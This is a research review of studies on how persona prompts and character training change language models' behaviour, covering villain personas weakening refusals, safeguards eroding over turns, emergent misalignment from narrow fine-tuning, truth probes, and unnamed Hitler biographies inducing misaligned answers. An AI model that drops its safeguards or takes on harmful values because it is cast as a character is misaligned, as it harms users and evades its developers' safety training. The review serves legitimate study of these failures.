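Models might also react to any change in the prompt, whoever it names. To check this, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, compared 162 personas, including political figures such as Fidel Castro, with 30 ways of saying "helpful assistant". In all seven models, the answers varied more between personas than between the paraphrases. On a test of popular misconceptions, GPT-3.5 scored 39 percentage points lower when playing a person with a fascist ideology than when playing its most accurate persona. This could be a reverse halo effect or a reasonable portrayal of someone who believes false things. Averaged over three tests, GPT-3.5's best and worst personas were 21 points apart, while GPT-4's were less than 5 points apart.

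### Depth and drift

In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues separately measure whether a model has taken on a character and whether it is just being rude in the character's voice, which a toxicity score can't distinguish. They tried to turn GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B into Stalin, the physicist Marie Curie, Lord Voldemort and Darth Vader. With every model they used both an instruction and biographical examples in the conversation, and they also trained versions of GPT-4.1 to be Voldemort and Stalin. They then tested each version on 30 items, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

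One score, for how deeply the model adopts the character, combines five measures of identity: whether the model gives the character's name, denies being an AI, denies playing a role, stays in character when asked to step out of it, and puts the character ahead of the assistant.

The other score measures drift in values. Two of its six parts measure how much less often the model refuses harmful requests and how readily it engages with them in character. A third measures whether safeguards weaken over a nine-turn conversation. Two more use questions about values, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. The last tests whether the character claims knowledge it could not have, such as knowledge of a modern programming language. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

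The table gives the results for Voldemort on GPT-4.1, including a second set of drift scores with Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge.

| How the researchers induced Voldemort | Depth | Drift | Drift according to Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the conversation | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Training, active only with a special tag | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Ordinary training | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Instruction | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

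All four versions introduce themselves as Voldemort, so a user could not tell them apart just by asking for a name. For Stalin, training produced more drift than the instruction did on a few of the value measures. When Llama was instructed to play Darth Vader, the persona was deep and the drift was moderate.

Curie is the most useful comparison because models adopted her deeply with almost no drift. Taking on a historical identity therefore does not by itself make a model behave worse. Berczi and colleagues got a similar result with a mystical persona that they had not designed but that some GPT-4o users had encountered. Its adoption depth was 0.81, and it still refused all 40 harmful requests. The harm in Voldemort's answers must therefore come from something about Voldemort, or at least from how the model interprets a request to play him.

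Claude mostly did not take on the role. When told to be Voldemort, it had a depth of 0.35, compared with 0.96 for Llama. On the questions about who it was, it scored 0.43 for identifying as Voldemort, compared with 0.95 for GPT-4.1. It rarely refused these questions, but it answered them largely as the assistant. The researchers suspect that this is because of how Anthropic trains Claude's character, which is plausible, but their experiment can't separate this from other differences between the companies' models. The Claude model they tested was also Haiku, Anthropic's small model, and a larger one might take on the role more readily.

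### How much the drift score can detect

None of the setups combined a shallow identity with high drift. But every setup tried to induce a character, so the experiment did not test whether a persona's values can leak into the assistant's own answers. The result therefore does not establish that those values affect behaviour only when the model also adopts the identity.

The drift score also counts only movement towards harm. Curie's result means that playing her made the models no worse, but the score can't show whether playing her or any other figure made them more honest or more generous.

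Curie also differs from Stalin in that she never governed, and several questions concern power, such as how a leader can silence critical journalists. A Stalin persona may give worse answers than a Curie persona partly because the questions are closer to what Stalin did as a ruler. Lincoln would be a better control because he also governed. The item about impossible knowledge is also odd because a Curie persona that boasted of its programming skills would score higher on drift without doing anything wrong.

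Most scores come from only eight samples per item. Raising this to 32 for the four Voldemort versions in the table barely changed the results. GPT-4.1 scored its own answers, but the second judge's scores were broadly similar, at least on those four versions.

The wording of the questions had a larger effect. Berczi and colleagues compared leading questions with open ones and found large differences:

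| What the item measured | Leading question | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| A tag-trained model describing itself as subordinate to the character | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Voldemort justifying his claims in character | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Tag-dependent versions admitting to playing a role | 0.95 | 0.45 |

The published scores rightly use the open wording. But if a leading question can sway the answer this much, a difference of 0.1 between two personas is weak evidence that they differ.

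One of their examples of weakening safeguards is less convincing. A model told to play Voldemort refused a question about dangerous chemicals at the third turn, then helped with one about suppressing the press at the ninth. Because the requests differed, the model might have answered the question about the press at the start. A fair test would make the same request at both turns.

Voldemort's drift was much smaller when the instruction gave only his name, although his depth was still 0.85. Voldemort is fictional and has no record apart from his villainy, so it would be worth repeating this with Stalin and Curie, which would be easy to do.

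### Moral views under role-play

Harmful requests test personas at the extremes, while a questionnaire can pick up smaller shifts, including ones that aren't for the worse. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) gave 15 models a standard 30-question survey of the moral foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Each model answered every question ten times as each of 100 invented personas, on a scale from 0 to 5.

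They calculated two numbers. If *σ* is the standard deviation of a persona's ten answers to one question, then robustness is

*R* = 1 / (average *σ* over all personas and questions).

To measure susceptibility, they averaged each persona's answers to each question, then took the standard deviation *τ* of these averages across the 100 personas. Susceptibility *S* is the average of *τ* over the 30 questions.

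The models differed much more in robustness than in susceptibility. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a robustness score of about 108, so its repeated answers typically varied by less than a hundredth of a point. Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3 scored about 3.3, so their answers typically varied by roughly 0.3 points. Susceptibility ranged from 0.66 to 1.04.

Robustness here means giving the same answer every time as the same persona, so Claude's robustness doesn't show that it resists personas as it resisted Voldemort. Its answers changed from one persona to another about as much as other models' did. This need not contradict *Personascope*, because the characters and questions here were much less objectionable. Claude may be quite willing to play a traditionalist with strong views on authority, and reluctant only when the character is a murderer.

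Costa and colleagues conclude that robustness comes mainly from post-training and susceptibility mainly from pretraining. A model's family accounts for 96% of the variation in robustness (on a logarithmic scale), which supports the claim about robustness. The evidence for the claim about susceptibility is weaker. Family accounts for 54% of the variation in susceptibility, which could be chance with only 15 models but is little evidence that family makes no difference. They also didn't test any models before post-training.

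*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* reports survey results for eight deliberately toxic personas on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3. The personas scored low on care and fairness, even when their scores for loyalty, authority or purity reached the maximum, so the models evidently didn't treat a bad person as someone with no morals. Nobody has heard of these personas, so they have no reputations, but the same survey could be given to models playing Stalin, Lincoln and Gandhi. The results might be more informative than a single score for harm. A Stalin persona might well show the same profile as the toxic personas, though one could predict that from his record just as well as from his reputation.

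### Villains who shout

Claude hardly took on the part of Voldemort. A model can also accept a villain's part and play it badly, as Yi, Jiang and colleagues found in *Too Good to be Bad* (2025). They had models play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels, from paragons such as Jean Valjean to villains such as Joffrey Baratheon. The prompt supplied a profile and a scene, and told the model it was an expert actor. Another model listed the places where the performance didn't fit the profile, rated the severity of each from 1 to 5, and the researchers calculated

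*S* = 5 − 0.5*D* − 0.1*Dₘ* + 0.15*T*,

where *D* is the total severity, *Dₘ* is the severity of the worst lapse and *T* is the number of turns the character speaks. A character with four turns and one lapse of severity 4 would get 5 − 2 − 0.4 + 0.6 = 3.2.

Paragons averaged 3.21, flawed but good characters 3.14, egoists 2.71 and villains 2.62. The models were weaker at playing villains than paragons, but the 0.59-point gap is moderate, about what a performance loses if its worst lapse becomes one point more severe.

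In one failure, Claude Opus 4.1 had to play two scheming fantasy rulers, each trying to outwit the other. It made them trade insults and threats until the scene became a shouting match. GLM-4.6, a Chinese model that ranked first at playing villains, wrote a tense conversation in which neither ruler revealed much. A softened villain may therefore lose his cunning and become openly aggressive rather than polite.

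This helps to reconcile the study with the one by Deshpande and colleagues, whose findings seem to contradict it. Perspective would give a ranting dictator a high toxicity score, while Yi and colleagues' judge would lower his score if his profile described him as patient and deceitful. Stalin, for example, rose to power largely through committees and appointments. A Stalin persona that shouts at everyone would seem very toxic but still be less evil than Stalin was.

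Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which they say makes it harder for models to play liars by teaching them to be honest and helpful. The Claude models' results support this, since they ranked between 10th and 16th of 18 on villains despite being near the top for general conversation. But Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3 took the two lowest places. Quality fell most between flawed characters and egoists, neither of whom are malicious. Among the villains, models did worse with "loyal" characters (an average penalty of 3.74) than with "cruel" ones (3.33), though only 23 villains were loyal.

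A simpler explanation is that schemers are hard to write. The writer has to hide a schemer's purpose from another character while revealing it to the reader, whereas a kind character can say what they mean. Testing the same models before and after safety training would separate the explanations, but Yi and colleagues didn't do this.

In *Fame Fades, Nature Remains*, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) also found that models portray immoral characters less well. They tested five open models and used GPT-4o as the judge. In interviews, characters with positive morals scored higher than those with negative morals on every model, by 0.05 to 0.30 points on a 5-point scale. Most personality traits, such as being anxious or calm, made less difference.

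The scoring may explain part of that gap. One of the five interview measures gives higher scores to characters who avoid toxic language, so an accurate portrayal of a nasty character would lose marks. But in longer scenes, where the measures did not include toxicity, quality also fell as the number of immoral characters rose.

These characters are all fictional. If the results carry over to real people, role-play scores will be hard to interpret as measures of reputation. A model that gives mild advice when playing Stalin may represent his character only weakly, or it may represent it strongly but be kept from acting on it by post-training. Comparing Stalin's score with an ordinary assistant's won't distinguish between these explanations. Comparing several tyrants on the same model is somewhat better, because post-training should soften all of them, although it may soften the most notorious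 ones more.

### When a famous name stops helping

Jun and colleagues also tested what a famous name adds to a written description. They gave models profiles of about 700 words for 109 famous fictional characters and 102 invented ones. In single-question interviews, the models portrayed the famous characters slightly better, presumably by drawing on what they had already learned about them. In scenes with three characters and 18 turns, this advantage mostly disappeared, and some models portrayed the invented characters better.

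The reason is unclear. The researchers say models come to rely more on the conversation than on prior knowledge. But when they measured attention in one small model, the share going to the conversation's history fell as the scene went on, while the share going to the reply in progress rose. They describe this as a shift towards prior knowledge, which seems to conflict with their first explanation.

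A persona's effect on behaviour can fade as well. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models with a persona at first followed more harmful requests than the ordinary assistant did, then moved towards the assistant's level as the conversation continued. This is the reverse of the weakening that *Personascope* looks for over nine turns. Both could happen, depending on whether the later turns keep reinforcing the character. For a historical figure, a one-question test will probably find the strongest effect of the name.

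### Caricature

Besides softening a portrait, a model can distort it by exaggerating whatever it treats as distinctive about the person. In *Who Holds the Pen?*, Lamia, Hossain and Khan (2025) had GPT-4o describe each of 197 events between 2000 and 2025 from two points of view, that of someone directly affected and that of someone more distant. For example, the speakers on the US Supreme Court's overturning of *Roe v. Wade* were a woman seeking an abortion and a pro-life advocate.

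To measure exaggeration, they also had the model describe each event without a persona and speak as each persona without an event. These texts marked the two ends of a scale, and a persona's account of an event scored higher the closer its language was to the persona end. Directly affected speakers averaged 0.458 and the others 0.384, a moderate difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash showed similar or weaker effects.

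"Exaggeration" may be too strong a word. A woman who has lost access to an abortion would naturally talk about herself more than a campaigner would, and the researchers had no real testimony to compare with the model's output. The personas are also roles in recent events rather than named historical figures. The study does show that GPT-4o emphasizes a speaker's identity more when the speaker has more at stake.

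*Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) makes the comparison missing here, between imitations and what the real people wrote. Models saw some of a real social media user's posts and then imitated that user. With nearly all the models, the imitations were usually more toxic than the user's typical post among those examples. So language models can exaggerate an ordinary person's rudeness, even though they tone down a fictional schemer.

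Researchers could do this with historical figures who left enough writing. They could have a model answer letters as Churchill or Stalin, without showing it the originals, and compare the tone with the real replies. If Stalin's persona were consistently more brutal than Stalin's own letters, the excess would be a sign that the model was using his reputation on top of his record. The result would also interest companies that sell conversations with historical figures. (They would need letters that are not already in the training data, which might be the hardest part.)

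### Do saints make a model better?

Almost all of this work concerns bad characters. Nobody seems to have tested whether telling a model to be Gandhi makes it behave better than it does as the assistant. Tests of historical role-play often concern something else. *CHARM* (2026), for example, tests whether a character from the past claims to know about modern inventions.

The closest result is from a Mandela persona in 2023, and it is not encouraging. The persona's toxicity was 0.13, about the same as with no persona, while "a good person" lowered it to 0.06. The model also answered 42% of the hostile requests as Mandela, compared with only 13% by default. Telling the model to imitate a specific person apparently made it more willing to answer hostile requests, even when that person was famous for forgiveness. Perhaps it treated the request as a writing exercise, and "a good person" gave it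 little to imitate except goodness.

Choosing an admired character also does little to keep a model safe during training. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) reports that models became worse at refusing harmful requests after they were trained to play characters such as Stephen Hawking. Ordinary role-play training lowered the average safety score of a small Llama model from 95 to 83. In *Persona Non Grata* (2026), when researchers used steering to induce personas in one model, a persona with kind traits became the easiest to misuse.

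Personas can make a model more careful. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), a "Safety Monitor" persona raised a model's refusal rate for manipulative requests from 53% to 71%. But that persona directly describes the desired behaviour, so the result doesn't show whether naming a figure with a good reputation would have the same effect.

A proper test would need tasks on which the ordinary assistant has room to improve. Modern chatbots already refuse most requests for dangerous chemicals, so playing a saint could hardly make them refuse more. Tasks such as admitting a mistake or sharing a reward with a rival in a game would leave more room. The researchers should compare Gandhi with "a good person" and with a less revered Indian politician of his time, to separate the effect of his name from the effect of being told to be good or to sound like a statesman.

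They would also have to decide what counts as better. In 1938 Gandhi advised the Jews of Germany to resist non-violently, and many of his admirers think this was terrible advice. A persona faithful to his record might tell someone in danger not to fight back, while one based on his reputation for kindness would help them escape.

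## Whether playing a figure changes what the model treats as true

When a model plays Stalin and defends the purges, its activations might still represent the claims in that defence as false, or the role might change how the model represents them. Tests of what a persona says, including those in *Personascope*, can't distinguish between these possibilities.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, by Benjamin Sturgeon, David Africa and Sid Black, examines the model's internals instead. Its role-play tests were mostly about science and history rather than morals and did not include a Stalin persona, but the method could also be applied to moral views.

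### Two kinds of falsehood

A truth probe is a probe trained to tell true statements from false ones. Sturgeon and colleagues trained theirs on 800 true and 800 false factual statements, using the activations at the end of each statement. The probe gives any new statement a score *s*, which they rescaled as

(*s* − *F*) / (*T* − *F*),

where *F* is the average score of false statements and *T* the average score of true ones. A typical falsehood therefore gets 0 and a typical truth gets 1. If false statements average −2 and true ones average 3, a statement that scores −1 is at 0.2, a fifth of the way from false to true.

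Someone playing Charles Darwin in 1882 should accept some claims that are now known to be false and reject some that are true. The researchers sorted statements in both ways:

| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | An aether filling space transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift |

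The main comparison is between the two kinds of falsehood, which cover similar topics and are equally false today. If playing Darwin only made the model more tolerant of false statements, their scores would rise together. If the score for the aether claim rises relative to the score for the claim about the Sun, the cause must involve what Darwin, or people of his time, believed.

Sturgeon and colleagues wrote 120 statements of each kind for each of 15 personas. Ten are real people: Herodotus, Thucydides, Ibn al-Haytham, Machiavelli, Ada Lovelace, Darwin, Nikola Tesla, Marie Curie, Alan Turing and Richard Nixon. The other five are anonymous types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. They used Llama 3.3 70B as the main model and repeated the key tests on the smaller Qwen 3 8B.

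They induced each persona in four ways. The two lightest were a detailed instruction and a set of up to 32 biographical questions and answers. They also fine-tuned the models on 300 replies written in character. The heaviest method was Open Character Training, which Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) developed in the paper of the same name to shape the assistant's own personality. In this study, it starts from a short description of the figure's voice and outlook. The model learns to prefer replies that fit the description over its own out-of-character replies, then trains on passages in which the character reflects on himself.

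The instruction and the simple fine-tuning both reliably got Llama to play the figure. When asked for details such as a name and birthplace, it answered as the figure 100% of the time with the instruction and 98% with the simple fine-tuning. With 32 biographical facts, it did so about half the time, and more often for famous people than for obscure ones.

### Saying it and standing by it

Every method raised the probe's scores for the figure's false beliefs relative to the matched falsehoods. The instruction produced a gap of 0.86 (in the probe's raw units, before rescaling), and the gap was positive for all 15 personas.

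But this gap appeared because all the scores fell, and those for the figure's beliefs fell least. At one layer of Llama, the instruction lowered the score by 0.91 for those beliefs, 1.88 for the matched falsehoods and 2.38 for simple timeless truths. Playing Darwin presumably doesn't make a model treat simple truths as less true, so most of the drop is probably a side effect of the changed prompt. On the rescaled measure, simple fine-tuning moved the figure's false beliefs only 5% of the way from false to true on Llama and 4% on Qwen.

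The researchers also tested how firmly the models held to the claims, using two methods adapted from *Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of how deeply models absorb false facts planted by training. In the first, they wrote a false claim into the model's reply and then responded, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the second, they asked a follow-up question whose answer depended on the claim. The table shows the results for Llama, including a version with emergent misalignment. They tested that version on different claims.

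| Training | Movement towards "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fine-tuning as the figure | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training as the figure | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

When challenged about the aether, the fine-tuned Darwin replied that he was no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. He backed down while still speaking as Darwin, so the low rate of defence doesn't mean that the model had dropped the persona. The fine-tuned personas defended true beliefs of their era 65% of the time but almost never defended the matched falsehoods.

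The modesty written into Darwin's instruction may explain part of this, since a Darwin who fully accepted the aether might give the same reply. It can't explain all of it, because the same personas stood by true claims far more often. But it makes their rate hard to compare with that of the misaligned model, which was not playing such a character.

Open Character Training had a deeper effect, as the trained personas also denied modern truths that people of their era would have rejected. They did so 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model, and all 15 personas showed an increase.

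How much the training changed the model internally is less certain. Training can rotate the direction that separates true from false, so the researchers retrained the probe for each fine-tuned model. The 0.12 in the table is the movement of the figure's beliefs minus that of the matched falsehoods, while the other two entries are movements with nothing subtracted. At a deeper layer, the same subtraction gives 0.20 for character training and roughly zero for simple fine-tuning. The character-training result drops to 0.04 with the original model's probe and rises to 0.39 with the original direction but a recalibrated scale. All the character-training estimates are positive, so the figure's beliefs probably did move, but the size of the change varies about tenfold with the method of measurement.

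### Claims that excuse atrocities

The largest shift came from training that involved no historical figure. Sturgeon and colleagues used three models that showed emergent misalignment after being trained on bad medical advice, either by them or by other researchers. They scored false statements in 13 categories, and the table shows how far some of these moved towards "true".

| False statements | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Qwen 3 8B |
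|---|---|---|---|
| Denying historical atrocities | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Praising the people responsible | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Conspiracy theories | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Innate racial or sexual inferiority | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Defending violence in general | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Simple facts, as a control | 0.01 | 0.08 | −0.02 |

The statements in the study closest to moral reputation are those praising dictators. One calls Stalin a great leader whose firm hand saved the Soviet Union, and others praise Hitler and Mao. After lessons in bad medicine, Llama's representation of such praise moved about a quarter of the way from false to true. Its representation of general defences of torture and genocide hardly moved, so it had not simply come to represent violence as acceptable.

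The effect does not depend on medical advice either. A version of Qwen 2.5 14B trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 1.3% of the time, yet atrocity denial moved by 0.23, more than any other category.

It is unclear why a model's judgments of historical figures should shift more than its judgments of moral principles. Perhaps, in ordinary text, praise for Hitler is a stronger sign of a bad character than a defence of torture is. Many kinds of people will defend torture in some circumstances, but few people other than extremists will defend Hitler. A model that had shifted towards a malicious character would then change its judgments most on the claims that best identify such a character. This explanation would be consistent with the persona selection model, but nobody has tested it.

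Some of these statements are also partly value judgments. It is a fact that Auschwitz was an extermination camp, but calling someone a "great leader" is partly a verdict, and the researchers counted the aligned stance as the true one. Lu, Song and Wang found that support and truth can lie along almost the same direction, so the probe could just as well be detecting greater approval of Stalin as a changed view of the facts.

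A bigger weakness of the comparison with role-play is that the personas were tested on beliefs from their era, while the misaligned models were tested on claims about atrocities. Nobody measured whether playing a figure makes a model treat praise for Stalin as more true, or whether emergent misalignment affects how a model treats claims about the aether.

Sturgeon and colleagues checked whether the misaligned models had simply had more training. They fine-tuned Llama to be Ada Lovelace with the same settings and the same amount of data (7,049 examples). False beliefs from her era moved 0.17 towards "true", compared with 0.44 for the atrocity claims in the misaligned model. The Lovelace model defended those beliefs 3% of the time, while the misaligned model defended the atrocity claims 46% of the time. The amount of training is therefore an unlikely explanation, at least for Lovelace, although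 the two models were tested on different claims.

The misaligned models' defense of false claims is also weaker evidence than it seems that they treat those claims as true, because a model can apparently defend a claim without representing it as any truer. When challenged on the claim that Pol Pot's evacuation of the cities was reasonable and harmless, one model just repeated it. Llama defended false claims more often than true ones (56% against 35%), which rules out a general refusal to back down. But it defended false claims at high rates in every category, including the simple facts, whose probe scores had barely moved.

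### What a truth probe measures

A truth probe might detect how probable a statement is, or whether it follows instructions, instead of whether it is true. True statements tend to be more probable than false ones, and an assistant that has learned to be honest is also following its instructions when it tells the truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests probes on cases where truth conflicts with these other properties. In one test, the model must put its answer in square brackets, and the probe compares a correct sum in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. A plain truth probe, trained on bare statements much as Sturgeon's was, ranked the correct answer above the wrong one only 7% of the time, which shows that it was mostly detecting whether the answer followed the instruction.

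They also had models play 15 characters who reject established facts, including a Ptolemaic astronomer, a medieval physician and a phrenologist. When they placed true and false answers after the same character's instruction, the plain probe ranked a true answer above a false one 61% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B, not much better than chance (50%).

This is less damaging to the earlier study than it sounds, because the plain probe read layer 18, while Sturgeon's main results come from layer 56. Sturgeon and colleagues had tested their probe on statements in a chat format. At layer 56 it ranked true statements above false ones 92% of the time, but at layers 24 to 30 it did no better than chance. Unfortunately, several of their supporting results, including the 0.12 for character training, come from layer 30.

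A control compared the figure's own biographical facts with facts from other sources. At that layer, the figure's own facts produced a gap of 0.88 between the two kinds of falsehood, shuffled facts about the other 14 personas produced 0.67, and facts from an encyclopedia produced 0.33. If these numbers are sound, about three quarters of the effect came from talking like someone from the past, and the rest from being Darwin in particular. This matters for a study of reputation because a persona's views could come from the period without the model drawing on anything about the person. On Qwen, however, only the figure's own facts produced a positive gap.

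A difference in initial plausibility probably doesn't explain why the figures' beliefs separated from the matched falsehoods. *Believe It or Not* found that the more plausible a false fact is to a model beforehand, the more easily training can implant it, and some of the figures' beliefs, such as the luminiferous aether, were serious theories. The figures' beliefs scored about 0.38 on Llama before fine-tuning, well above a typical falsehood, but the matched falsehoods started with similar scores. A second probe could also tell the two groups apart with 95% accuracy, along a direction almost perpendicular to the one for truth. The model apparently represents what people of an era would accept separately from what is true.

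The best support for the conclusion about role-play comes from a better probe. von Klinski and colleagues added training examples in which an instruction demands the wrong answer, so that truth and obedience conflicted. The new probe ranked true answers above false ones about 98% of the time, even when both followed the character's instruction. While playing a flat-earther, then, Llama still carries the information that the Earth is round. The answers were also ones the models had written themselves, whereas Sturgeon's team placed ready-made statements in the user's message. (Sturgeon and colleagues report that moving the statements into the assistant's reply changed little.)

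*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict this. The researchers trained a probe for Google's Gemma 3 27B on factual yes-or-no questions. They included versions in which the user had declared an "opposite day" and wanted every answer reversed, so that the probe wouldn't merely track the expected answer. They then gave the model a ready-made conversation in which a chatbot comes to claim that it is conscious. At the start, the probe scored "No" as the factual answer to "Do you experience qualia?" (conscious sensations), but by the end it scored "Yes" as the factual answer. Its scores on general science questions stayed roughly the same.

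A conversation about the spiritual power of chakras had the same effect as the one about machine consciousness, which is an awkward topic for a test of facts. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the readings swung back and forth as the model took each side. The readings changed much less after a science-fiction story, even one about a language model becoming conscious. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the readings follow the role the model is playing at the time, and that its underlying knowledge hasn't changed.

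Part of the disagreement may come from where each team read the model's activations. Lampinen's team read them at the word "Yes" or "No" in the model's own reply, where the answer that suits the role is hard to distinguish from the true one. Sturgeon's team read them at the end of someone else's statement. A model could easily encode both what suits the role and what is true, and then the result depends on which one the probe finds. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that even context that should be irrelevant to a statement can shift such readings considerably.

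### From the aether to morality

None of this shows what happens to moral judgments during role-play. When Sturgeon's team generated the figures' beliefs, they allowed social assumptions since overturned, but excluded religious claims, matters of taste and anything still debatable. They therefore tested the Machiavelli persona on the errors of Renaissance science and medicine, but not on whether a prince may break his word.

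Playing a figure might change a model's moral views more easily than its factual ones. Its training data contains almost nothing by modern writers in favour of the aether, but plenty of sincere argument on both sides about mercy and order. Lampinen and colleagues found that a direction for "ethical" answers reversed on opposite day, so that unethical answers scored as ethical. But they used the simple version of their probe, which may only have tracked which answer the user wanted, and they don't report a corrected version for ethics.

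The personas were also a fairly respectable group, with Machiavelli and Nixon the main exceptions. On Llama, the Nixon persona showed one of the two smallest effects from biographical facts, presumably because most factual beliefs of the 1970s are still current. To test a Stalin persona, researchers would need moral claims that he endorsed and other Bolsheviks of his generation disputed, and a probe that stays reliable when the model is in character. They could then check whether the probe's score for "Terror against class enemies is justified" rises relative to competing claims while the model plays him, and whether it drops again when the role ends.

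### Performing a character or becoming it

*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* quotes a Twitter argument over how to describe a model in this position, between the philosopher David Chalmers and Jack Lindsey, an Anthropic researcher and co-author of the persona selection model. "Claude doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant," Chalmers wrote, adding that the two differ even in behaviour and function. Someone who realizes the role of a doctor has what it takes to be one, while someone who role-plays a doctor only acts like one.

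Lindsey asked what Chalmers would say about a transcript in which the model writes John F. Kennedy's lines, such as "I was born in 1917." It seems odd to say that the model realizes Kennedy. One could say it realizes its own conception of Kennedy, but that sounds very much like role-play. Lindsey added that if the assistant is different, either post-training has set it apart from other characters or it is special because it never existed outside the model. He considers the first an empirical question and thinks a lot of the evidence is against it.

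Marks and colleagues report in the persona selection paper that models use the same internal features for the assistant as for people in their training text. For example, when researchers strengthen a feature that is active on sarcastic human writing, the assistant becomes sarcastic.

*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* takes a third position, that the assistant fits the facts better than a simulated figure does. A simulated Kennedy can't telephone his wife or sign a cheque, and he would have trouble explaining why he knows every common programming language. A model that represents itself as an AI assistant correctly predicts that it will encounter users and software tools. On this view, shared features don't count for much, because a man who came to believe he was Jesus would presumably still use the same brain to represent the world and change only his beliefs about who he was.

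Chalmers's broader position emphasises behaviour. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes chatbots as "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs" that belong to the conversation thread, not to the model as a whole. Dung and Thormann (2026) quote his definition of interpretationism, the view that a system believes something if its behaviour can be suitably interpreted that way. By that standard, the fine-tuned Darwin is a poor candidate for believing in the aether, since he abandons the claim when first challenged. The Darwin produced by character training is a better candidate, because such personas usually defend their claims and reason from them. Realizing a character would then be a matter of degree, and with enough training a model might realize even Kennedy.

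The probe results show that Llama still represents modern facts as true while playing a figure, but this supports Chalmers less than it first seems to. If Llama speaks as Darwin and still represents the aether as false, Darwin seems to be a performance, with the assistant still present underneath. Sturgeon and colleagues designed their comparison of falsehoods partly to capture this distinction. However, the assistant's beliefs are also the modern consensus, on which they trained the probe. A persona of a living astronomer would pass the same test, and nobody would conclude that the model had become her. The model may therefore privilege modern facts without privileging the assistant.

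Two further experiments would address the dispute more directly. Researchers could train an assistant to hold a harmless false belief, have it play a figure who knew the truth, and see whether the probe tracks the assistant's belief or the figure's. They could also repeat the Darwin tests on a pretrained model, which has no assistant to return to. If Darwin's false beliefs were just as shallow in that model, post-training could not be what sets the assistant apart.

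## Describing a figure without naming them

If a prompt tells a model to play Stalin, a cruel answer may show only that the model follows instructions. Researchers can avoid this problem by leaving out both the name and the request to play a role. They give the model harmless facts about the figure's life and then ask about something else.

Berczi and colleagues described Adolf Hitler without naming him by placing up to 32 biographical facts in a conversation. No single fact identified him, and none concerned politics or ethics. For each number of facts, they measured identity with five questions, such as the speaker's name and year of birth. They also measured alignment (how well the answers matched the values expected of a harmless assistant) with five open questions. These included what the model would do as ruler of the world, what it thought about men and women, and which historical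 figures it would invite to dinner.

They asked every question 20 times, each time in a new conversation, so each measurement combines 100 answers. They used GPT-4o mini to check whether the identity answers matched Hitler and to score the open answers from 0 to 100.

On Llama 3.3 70B, the share of identity answers that matched Hitler passed 50% at about six facts and was close to 100% by 15. GPT-4.1 levelled off at around 90%. Alignment fell on both models:

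| Questions | Model | Number of facts | Score without facts | Score with facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five main questions | Llama 3.3 70B | 5 to 10 | about 92 | about 53 |
| Five main questions | Llama 3.3 70B | 32 | about 92 | 20 to 30 |
| Five main questions | GPT-4.1 | 32 | not stated | 70 to 80 |
| Wider set of 38 | Llama 3.3 70B | not stated | about 91 | about 74 |
| Emergent-misalignment questions in the wider set | Llama 3.3 70B | not stated | about 91 | about 68 |

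The count in the first row is uncertain, because an earlier draft by Berczi and colleagues gives about ten facts for the same drop.

The wider set also covers daily life, science and ethics, and AI and society. The drop is smaller on this set, which suggests that the five main questions were unusually sensitive to this persona. That isn't surprising, since one of them asks a Hitler persona what it would do with absolute power. The midpoint of six facts is also approximate. If 50 out of 100 answers match, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 60%, and that is too narrow because the 100 answers come from only five questions.

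Despite these limits, this is the closest test so far of whether a model's behaviour follows a figure's character. The conversation contains no name, no instructions and no bad behaviour to copy. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues also put narrow examples in the conversation and got misaligned answers to unrelated questions from models in four families. But according to Kim, Berczi and Ududec, earlier experiments that used only the conversation included examples of the bad behaviour itself. A model can continue a pattern of bad answers without knowing who would give them, but to get from a person's harmless habits to harmful opinions, it has to draw on what it already knows about that person.

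### Harmless figures and facts about nobody

That argument assumes that a long list of facts about a person doesn't by itself weaken a model's safeguards. The best evidence for this is a follow-up by Kim and colleagues, which tested nine figures on thirteen models. The models' identification with a figure passed 50% within 3 to 10 facts. Models fully adopted the harmless figures with almost no misalignment, but with the harmful figures they gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions at rates of up to 80%.

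The 80% is a maximum, not a typical rate, but the contrast with the harmless figures matters more than the exact number. If having a long conversation or adopting a human identity were enough to cause misalignment, the harmless figures would have shown it too. The misalignment must depend on something about the particular person, as Marie Curie's results in *Personascope* also suggested.

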